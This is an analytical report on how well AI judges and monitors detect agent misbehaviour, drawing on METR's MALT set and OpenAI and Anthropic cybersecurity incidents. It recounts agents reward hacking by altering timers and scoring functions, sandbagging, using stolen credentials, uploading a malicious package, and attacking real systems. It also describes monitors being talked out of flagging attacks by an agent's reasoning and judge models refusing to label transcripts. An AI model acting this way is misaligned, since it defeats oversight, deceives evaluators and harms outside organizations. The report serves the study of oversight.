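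*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports a similar result for a judge that looked for failures on the user's side of the conversation. A human annotator found such failures in only 10 of 100 transcripts. The judge agreed with the annotator 77% of the time, less than the 90% it would have reached by passing every transcript, and its kappa was 0.142. These figures imply that it caught 4 of the 10 failures and wrongly flagged 17 of the 90 transcripts without one.

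Kappa also depends on how common violations are, even for the same judge. Suppose a judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its kappa is 0.85 if half the transcripts contain violations, but 0.40 if only 2% do, because most of its flags are then false alarms. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary use, so a high kappa on a test set can overstate how well the judge will do in practice.

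### People compared with judges

The kappa between two people gives some idea of what to expect from a judge on the same transcripts. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in material that agents read, three people labeled whether each agent had followed the planted instruction. Their kappa was 0.85, so they found the task fairly clear. GPT-4o-mini, used as a single judge, had a kappa of only 0.53 against the human consensus and caught 60% of the cases that people had labeled as compliance. The benchmark's main judging method caught 95%, so GPT-4o-mini's misses were mostly due to its weakness as a judge.

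A judge can also agree with people more than the people agree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for made-up values in long transcripts of AI agents working in teams. The kappa among the experts was 0.398, because finding every such value depends on how strict the reader is. The AI judge's agreement with the experts' majority vote was 0.707. A majority vote smooths out differences in strictness, so an expert would probably also agree more with the other experts' majority than with any one of them. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert.

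When human labels are scarce, researchers sometimes check one AI judge against another. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On one type of task their kappa fell to 0.52, because they used different thresholds for what counted as noise. People then labeled a small set of difficult runs, including 23 on which the two judges had agreed, and gave five of those 23 a different label. These runs were unusually hard, so the result doesn't estimate the judges' normal error rate. But it does show that two judges from different developers can make the same mistake on an agent's transcript, as Mikhailov and colleagues found for chatbot answers.

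### METR's labeled transcripts

A much larger set of labels comes from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had started using AI judges in its evaluations but had no reliable labels to test them against. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models worked on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them. They found one of the behaviors they were looking for in 1,676 and judged the other 1,014 clean.

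The two behaviors that matter most here are reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's author didn't intend. In one run, an agent that had to make a training script faster submitted the reference model as its own result instead of training one. METR also counts it as reward hacking when an agent ignores explicit limits, such as a ban on hand-written training data. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, for example to hide a dangerous skill from testers.

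To find reward hacking, METR searched old runs for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from a model, and then people reviewed each case. This gave 103 examples that nobody had prompted. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no clear cases, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or secretly refuse them. The agent's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have revealed that the behavior was prompted, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the mentions out, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR made 1,505 transcripts this way.

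The way METR collected the transcripts probably makes judges look better than they are. METR's search could easily have missed a reward hack with an ordinary score and no telltale words, so judges' recall on MALT is measured only on violations that METR found. The sandbagging is also often blatant, since the agent announces its plan in its reasoning, and METR warns that real cases could be much subtler.

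METR also presumed that 8,229 transcripts were clean without human review. It expects about 6% of these labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong, which is almost five times the number of natural reward hacks in the set. Some of the mislabeled transcripts may contain only minor behaviors, such as giving up early. METR left the unreviewed transcripts out of its tests of judges, but the estimate suggests how much a search can miss.

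### How the judges did

METR split each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in each chunk so that the judge knew the task, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. It then chose a cutoff that would flag 5% of clean transcripts, because it estimated that its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At this cutoff, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The 87% has a margin of error of six or seven points because there were only about 100 examples of reward hacking.

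Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. However, few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. Judges caught less sandbagging without the reasoning. An agent that fails on purpose can leave a transcript that looks like an honest failure.

Judges missed some obvious reward hacks. One agent had to make a program run faster. It changed the clock that the scoring script used, so that each second of running time counted as a thousandth of a second. In a code comment, the agent described this as a trick to shrink "the notion of time seen by the scorer". OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge, gave the run a 0 for reward hacking and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also found, by other means, a few obvious reward hacks that its judges had missed.

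GPT-5 was the best judge overall, and Claude judges did rather poorly. The cause is unclear. Claude judges may have been lenient toward their own family, since the prompted sandbagging transcripts all came from a Claude model, but METR also used one prompt for every judge and suspected that it didn't suit Claude. METR also tried telling judges which model had produced the sandbagging transcripts, which didn't change their accuracy. This fits Anthropic's author-label tests, in which stronger judges hardly changed their scores.

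### The same test with newer judges

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano from the original study. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

In one run that every judge caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It noticed that its code shared a software library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function to pass every answer. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would then run as if "every submission is correct".

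Newer judges are much better than older ones at catching reward hacking but hardly better at catching sandbagging. A likely reason is that some sandbagging leaves no evidence in the transcript. The gain on reward hacking may be smaller than it looks, because much of MALT has been public since October 2025 and developers may have included it in the newer judges' training data.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. They suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. In a real review, refusals could have the same effect as leniency if the software treats a missing verdict as a pass. If the judge mostly refuses transcripts that contain something alarming, the review would then miss the cases it most needs to find.

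Even a good judge creates a lot of work when violations are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain reward hacking, and a judge catches 87% of it with a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 174 real cases and 490 clean transcripts, so people have to read 664 transcripts to confirm the 174. The judge still misses 26 cases, and a lower cutoff that catches some of them will also produce more false alarms.

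Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every violation, but are extremely useful for estimating how common violations are. The estimate can still be accurate when the judge gets individual transcripts wrong, provided that someone has measured how often it does so. Otherwise the estimate can be badly off. In the example, the judge flags 6.6% of transcripts when the true rate is 2%. Correcting for the judge's errors works only if its recall on the agent under review is the same as in the test, which wouldn't be true if the judge were lenient toward models from its own family. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a company's models can fairly audit each other.

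### Scores that correlate with human scores

Some developers check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behavior, such as sabotage or flattery that feeds a user's delusions. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

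Spearman correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. But a judge can put transcripts in the right order and still be much too lenient. Suppose people give five transcripts scores of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but Bloom normally counts a score of 7 or more as showing the behavior, so people find it in three transcripts and the judge finds it in one.

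Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends, so it probably wasn't as lenient as the judge in this example. Only a few transcripts got a low score from one side and a high score from the other. These were either full of technical jargon or showed borderline behavior that people and the judge interpreted differently.

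But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, and three or four transcripts per behavior are too few to show whether the judge is lenient about any particular one. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions using the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they think this is partly why those two models did best.

They also had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Stable scores make comparisons between models less noisy, but a judge with a blind spot can give the same wrong score every time.

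### When Claude reviews the flags

Another way to check a judge is to review the transcripts it flags. One group of researchers did this after using Petri, another of Anthropic's auditing tools, to test seven models against 205 rules drawn from Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 4.5 played the user and tried to provoke violations in conversations of up to 30 turns. After a judge had scored the transcripts, Claude reviewed the flagged ones and decided which contained real violations. The researchers spot-checked the results, but Claude alone confirmed most of the violations.

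| Agent | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed by Claude | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 58% |

Claude confirmed only 129 of the 310 flags. Either most of the flags were false alarms or the second review was too lenient, and we can't tell which without human labels for all of them. The published violation rates depend heavily on which flags we count. Sonnet 4.6's rate is 9.8% with all its flags but 2.0% with only the confirmed ones. A second review that only checks flags also can't recover violations that the first one missed.

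Claude confirmed 35% of the flags against Claude models and 51% of those against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The gap could mean that Claude was lenient toward its own family, but it could also mean that the other models' violations were more clear-cut, since Anthropic had not trained them to follow Claude's constitution. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same number of flags, and Claude confirmed 30 of Sonnet 4's and 33 of Gemini 3 Pro's, which suggests that any leniency was small.

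The researchers ran a similar audit against OpenAI's published rules, and the gap nearly disappeared. Claude confirmed 11 of 30 flags against Sonnet 4.6 (37%), 12 of 32 against Gemini 3 Pro (38%), and 73 of 182 against various GPT models (40%). Together, the two audits are weak evidence of favoritism. A better test would have people, or at least a judge from another developer, review the same flags.

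### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge may also become more lenient simply because it has many rules to apply. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They used six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 57 rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. Each judge evaluated 500 chatbot conversations against one rule at a time in separate calls, then against all the rules in a single call per conversation.

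In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it was given all 57 rules. Its reasoning for the second verdict, shown on Liao and colleagues' project page, includes "maybe a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer". The judge identified the problem both times but treated it as less serious when it had the full list.

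Verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount on 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost all the changes were toward leniency. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being concise or warm, where leniency does little harm. But the full list also made all six judges less likely to find violations of a rule against pursuing goals that the model had not been given, and such violations are one of the main things a safety review of an agent is meant to find.

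Liao and colleagues also checked whether the judges were just bad at combining their verdicts on separate rules. In the single call, they had each judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. The overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, so the judges could combine them, and the full list had instead changed how they applied the individual rules.

Liao and colleagues measured the overall effect by counting how often a judge's verdict on the full list of rules differed from the verdict implied by its separate calls on each rule. A judge that finds a response breaks any one rule should also find that it breaks the list as a whole. The two verdicts differed on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

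Part of this increase could come from false alarms in the separate calls. If each call wrongly flags 1% of clean responses, and the errors are independent, 57 calls will flag 44% of clean responses at least once. This doesn't explain why verdicts on individual rules became more lenient, but it does mean the one-rule verdicts aren't always correct. Liao and colleagues have no answer key to check the verdicts against. They note that courts read a law as a whole, so one rule can reasonably change how we interpret another. The melatonin case is harder to defend this way, because the part of Haiku's reasoning shown on the project page doesn't mention any other rule that would excuse the advice.

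This leniency is general, and the six judges came from several developers, so replacing a judge from the same family as the model being judged with an outside one wouldn't remove it. The study used chatbot conversations, and nobody knows whether the effect is larger or smaller on long agent transcripts. The effect could matter for audits like Anthropic's, whose rubric has several dozen entries, if the judge scores many of them in one call.

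When Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on every rule, three became more consistent than with a simple prompt, but Haiku 5.5 and another judge became less consistent. Training a judge to match the verdicts it gave when shown a single rule worked better, as did rewriting the rules to clarify how they relate to each other. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Liao and colleagues point out that they could just as well have trained the judge to make its single-rule verdicts as lenient as its verdicts on the full list.

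A developer could avoid the problem by checking each rule in a separate call, but this is expensive for long transcripts. At the earlier price of 80 cents per reading, 57 calls would cost about $46 per transcript, or $456,000 for 10,000 transcripts. Discounts for rereading the same text would lower the cost. A cheaper compromise is to check only the few most serious rules separately and check style rules in a single call.

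## What happened when investigators relied on related models?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, investigators had models from the agents' own developer read most of the logs. The violations were real and serious, unlike most of those in the experiments on judges. But these were investigations rather than experiments, so they show the judges' mistakes more clearly than the causes.

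### An OpenAI model reads OpenAI's agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. Agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them used the resulting message board. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most did so to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

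Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to analyze this material with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models.

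About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (10%) in the main set, which covered agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. So Sol was mostly judging another model from the same developer, and sometimes judging itself in a fresh context. We don't know how closely the two models are related, because OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the internal one. OpenAI had also deactivated that model, so the investigators couldn't question it.

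The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a sample of the others, and wrote up the most notable examples. A lenient analyst could cause a violation to be missed at any of these steps. A person can correct an overly mild description by comparing the write-up with the transcript, but is unlikely to see an entry that Sol never listed.

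### The stolen credentials

METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, and labeled the change as temporary diagnostics. The Sol agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive.

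The investigators then asked a second Sol agent to review the episode. It replied that the first one might have made the behavior sound too serious. It argued that the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and that, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) compared accepting the first excuse to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job. The second excuse is no better, since an agent with the owner's permission would have had little need for stolen credentials.

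In another case, an agent considered loading its code in a different way because that would be "less suspicious". METR lists this among the strongest signs that agents wanted to avoid being noticed by people. An analysis agent played it down, arguing that the first agent was worried about an automatic filter. That explanation may be correct, but the published excerpt is too short to tell.

Such excuses matter because one of the investigation's more reassuring findings depends on Sol's judgment. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but Sol's searches found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support. But if Sol tended to explain such signs away, its searches would have produced the same result even if the transcripts contained many more of them.

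The search for agents that had considered alerting a human also produced errors in the agents' favor. Only three to six of the ten cases it returned were real. With so few cases, this could easily be chance.

METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. Sol agents had knowingly taken part in the forbidden activity, and the investigators worried that reading about agents helping each other might make an analyst more likely to join in. They saw no specific case of lying, and no evidence that either reviewer of the stolen-credentials episode had understated the deception on purpose, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

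### Exaggeration as well as excuses

The investigators also feared the opposite error, that Sol would make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The agents' messages could easily give that impression because they were full of references to teams, owners, deadlines and vetoes, but in practice the system sometimes broke down. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected within about 40 seconds. An analyst that took the messages at face value might describe this as an approval process.

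This second error makes same-family leniency a less obvious explanation. Leniency should make the agents look better behaved, but there is no reason it would make their attack look better organized. If the judge took the agents' text at face value, that would explain both errors. The argument isn't conclusive. METR feared this exaggeration but didn't measure it, and a model that overrates its family's work in general might also overrate its family's hacking.

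Sol also made mistakes unrelated to excusing anyone. It left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another Sol agent reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol's results also depended heavily on the criteria. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. METR thinks the 20% is too low because Sol interpreted the criteria narrowly.

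The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although nobody could have read so much text in six days. Albergotti reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

Sol was more reliable when its answers were easy to check. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and had Sol identify their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. We can therefore be more confident about who posted each message than about what the agents intended.

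### Anthropic's search through its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its past cybersecurity tests for similar cases, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, examines those three in detail and adds a fourth. In all four, a Claude model was working on a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model attacked real organizations.

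The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic had AI agents look through the material, a method called "agentic search", but they missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while collecting transcripts for METR. One contained the fourth incident, an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

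This miss resulted from the choice of transcripts rather than from a lenient judge, because the judge never received the log that contained the violation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

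Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of recall. If the review had a 70% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, it would still catch all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran this scan, and AI agents had already helped find three of them. If Claude fails to recognize some kind of violation, both scans could have missed it.

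The wide scan makes it less likely that many more incidents like these four exist. It gives much less assurance about violations that leave no trace of internet access, because Claude never reviewed transcripts without such a trace.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

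Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site most Python users install software from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the run, its chain of thought described the internet around it as simulated.

To test whether this belief explained the behavior, Anthropic edited the transcript shortly before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the system was real, and reran the model from that point. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. If the belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed the behavior.

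The belief still had some influence. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was on the public internet, in every run Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package there, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

The July explanation didn't fit Claude Opus 4.7 either. That model wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website, and it assumed the exercise covered the site because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that the attack was not authorized.

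Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence at all. Researchers showed each tool result from the run on its own to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system.

| How the model interpreted the evidence | Mythos 5 during the run | Fresh instances of Mythos 5 | Internal research model during the run | Fresh instances of the internal model |
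|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of a real system | 1% | 79% | 31% | 66% |
| As a sign of a simulation | 72% | – | 38% | – |
| As ambiguous, or not discussed | 27% | – | 31% | – |

The internal research model was involved in another of the incidents. The figures for it cover only the part of its run when it was debating whether the internet was real.

Some of the difference comes from the method, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the agent could ignore. But even among the results Mythos 5 discussed, it interpreted fewer than 2% as real during the run. Anthropic reports no matching test with results from simulated systems, which is a more serious gap. If the fresh instances called most of those real too, the 79% would be much less impressive.

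The result suggests that Mythos 5 could recognize a real system and that something about its long run led it to the wrong conclusion. Self-attribution bias may have contributed, since the agent had already committed to a plan. But the fresh instances also lacked the instruction about having no internet access, the fictional scenario, and hundreds of steps of earlier reasoning, and any of these could explain the difference.

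The model's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers shortly after it had committed to the upload, in about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and in almost none later.

Twice during the run, a summary replaced the earlier conversation to save space. Acknowledgments dropped to nearly zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. The experiments on self-attribution bias didn't test such summaries, and this one run shows no consistent effect.

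Language models did most of the grading that produced these percentages, and people could not check all of it. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates.

### A monitor accepts the agent's story

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the fact, then passes its flags through a second filter. Anthropic ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript with and without the agent's reasoning.

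| Agent | Monitor sees the reasoning | Monitor doesn't see the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | Catches the incident because the agent mentions the harm | Probably misses the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |

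Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, and that the activity was therefore permitted and did no real harm. The tool calls and their results contained enough evidence to raise suspicion, but the monitor discounted that evidence when it also saw the agent's explanation.

The internal research model's reasoning, by contrast, helped the monitor catch the attack. The agent eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and said so in its reasoning. The monitor didn't flag the tool calls or their results, so it would probably have missed the incident without that statement. Hiding the reasoning would therefore have exposed the other attack but concealed this one. Judges also caught less sandbagging and fewer secret side tasks in tests where they couldn't see the agent's reasoning.

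The increase from 1% to 50% doesn't necessarily mean the monitor became more accurate. Hacking was the assigned task in these exercises, so a monitor that sees only the actions might also flag an agent that attacks the permitted target. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks, for example, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the internet. To know whether hiding the reasoning helps overall, we would need the monitor's false-positive rate on exercises in which the agent stayed within bounds.

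The monitor's instructions may also have contributed to the miss. Anthropic designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, although it was also supposed to catch unusually reckless actions like these. Another Anthropic safeguard, the auto mode in its coding tool Claude Code, checks each action before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects the second figure is so low because auto mode has instructions not to block the intended activity in hacking exercises, and the internal model's run looked like an ordinary exercise.

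### Persuasion, weak judgment or kinship?

The excuses in both cases are what we would expect if models judge related models leniently. But neither investigation reports giving the same logs to a judge from another developer, which would be necessary to show that the relationship caused the excuses. METR names only GPT-5.6 Sol and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which sorted messages by topic. Anthropic compared only Claude models. Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI currently falls short. That fairly describes Sol's work here, but we don't know whether Claude or Gemini would have done better.

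The test with Mythos 5's reasoning is the best evidence that the agent's text persuaded the monitor, because the agent, its actions and the monitor all stayed the same. But the relationship between the models could also explain the result. Removing the reasoning removes both the agent's argument and a long passage in a Claude model's style, which may be familiar to another Claude model. Researchers could separate the two by having an unrelated model reword the reasoning without changing the argument. If the monitor still missed the attack, the argument would be the more likely cause.

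People can also be persuaded this way. When Anthropic's staff published the July explanation, they accepted what the agents had written about their situation, and they took about six weeks to correct it. They were in a hurry, and some may have wanted to believe the more comfortable explanation, but being related to the model can't have caused their mistake.

Human reviewers are sometimes less strict than automated monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers who dismissed some of the monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

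Weak judgment could explain much of what happened in the OpenAI case, where Sol also made mistakes that didn't favor the agents. It may have contributed in Anthropic's case too. Anthropic inserted questions into the incident transcripts, including whether the reasoning so far had been biased, and had nine Claude models answer as if the earlier actions had been their own. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 admitted bias about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost always did.

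All of these models belong to the same family, so family membership alone can't explain such a large difference. Mythos 5 may have been defending its own actions, but it also admitted bias only about 37% of the time on the internal research model's transcript. That looks more like a general reluctance to admit bias, perhaps with some extra leniency toward itself. The two transcripts contain different behavior, so the gap between 23% and 37% doesn't measure any extra leniency.

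In the same comparison, Opus 4.8, the model behind the persuaded monitor, admitted bias on the internal model's transcript about as rarely as Mythos 5 did. These two models were also the least likely to acknowledge that the systems were real, both on that transcript and on the Mythos 5 one. Anthropic may therefore have been using one of the Claude models most easily misled by this particular story, and a newer Claude model might have caught the attack. This is only a plausible guess, because the questions presented the actions as the model's own, while a monitor reads them as someone else's.

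In the OpenAI case, the models may also have shared a blind spot because of similar training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board. If Sol had similar training, it might treat approval from fellow agents as legitimate both when it acts and when it judges, which would fit the second reviewer's excuse very well. METR's investigation did not cover whether this training caused the behavior.

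METR didn't have an independent judge, even though it is independent of OpenAI. The difference between an independent organization and an independent judge also matters for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report from the institute. A second organization adds an independent judge only if it doesn't also rely on Claude.

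METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's own tests, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. That could allow a fuller comparison between judges. Outside researchers can already run a smaller one by giving the published Mythos 5 transcript to GPT and Gemini judges, with and without the reasoning, to see whether they also accept the simulation story. A single transcript can't show how common the bias is, but if those judges accepted the story just as readily, the monitor's relation to the model it was judging would be a much less likely explanation for its mistake.

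## Does using another family's judge, or hiding the author, remove the bias?

A developer that wants to reduce the bias of self-judging can use a different judge or change what the judge reads. No single change works on every cause of missed violations:

| Change | Self-attribution bias | Self-preference and same-family leniency | General leniency | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge in a fresh context | Removes most of it | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
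| Hidden author name | Little effect | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reworded text | Untested | Removes part of it | No effect | No effect |
| Hidden reasoning | Untested | May help | Helps if the judge believes the agent's excuses | No effect |
| Judge from another developer | Removes it | Removes it, but the judge may favor its own family | Depends on the judge | Removes only those the new judge lacks |

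### What an outside judge changes

Using a judge from another developer rules out leniency toward the judge's own model family, but that judge may be weaker or more permissive in general. It may also have learned different rules and flag conduct that the agent's developer allows.

A judge from another model family can also put an agent at a disadvantage. If a GPT judge is lenient toward GPT agents, a Claude agent will look worse by comparison than it should.

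Letting each judge read only other families' transcripts prevents self-judging, but it also means that the agents face different judges. Suppose three developers' agents behave identically, and judges A, B and C flag 10%, 15% and 20% of transcripts because they differ in strictness. Agent A, judged by B and C, gets an average flag rate of 17.5%, while agent C, judged by A and B, gets 12.5%. The developer with the strictest judge gains an advantage without any favoritism. To correct for this, researchers need to estimate each judge's strictness, as the same-family regression does.

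The confidentiality problem is easier to solve, because a developer can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Such a judge will often be weaker than the developer's best model, but its mistakes may also differ more from that model's.

### When two judges miss the same violations

Suppose a family judge and an outside judge each miss 20% of violations, and a developer investigates every transcript that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations. If they miss the same violations, adding the second judge leaves the miss rate at 20%.

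Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each judge misses a share *m* of violations, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Violations both judges miss | Violations at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.07 | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 0.42 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
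| 0.60 | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% |

The three middle values come from experiments in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. Nobody has published the correlation for missed violations in agent transcripts, so the table only illustrates how much that correlation could matter.

### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

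*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure corrects for chance, much as kappa does. For example, if two independent models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final answer.

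Nine judges then graded written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes like their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and grades was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

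A judge without an answer key compares an answer with the one it would give, so it will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. This can happen without favoritism, and a judge from another developer can do it too.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. All these models are now old, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests.

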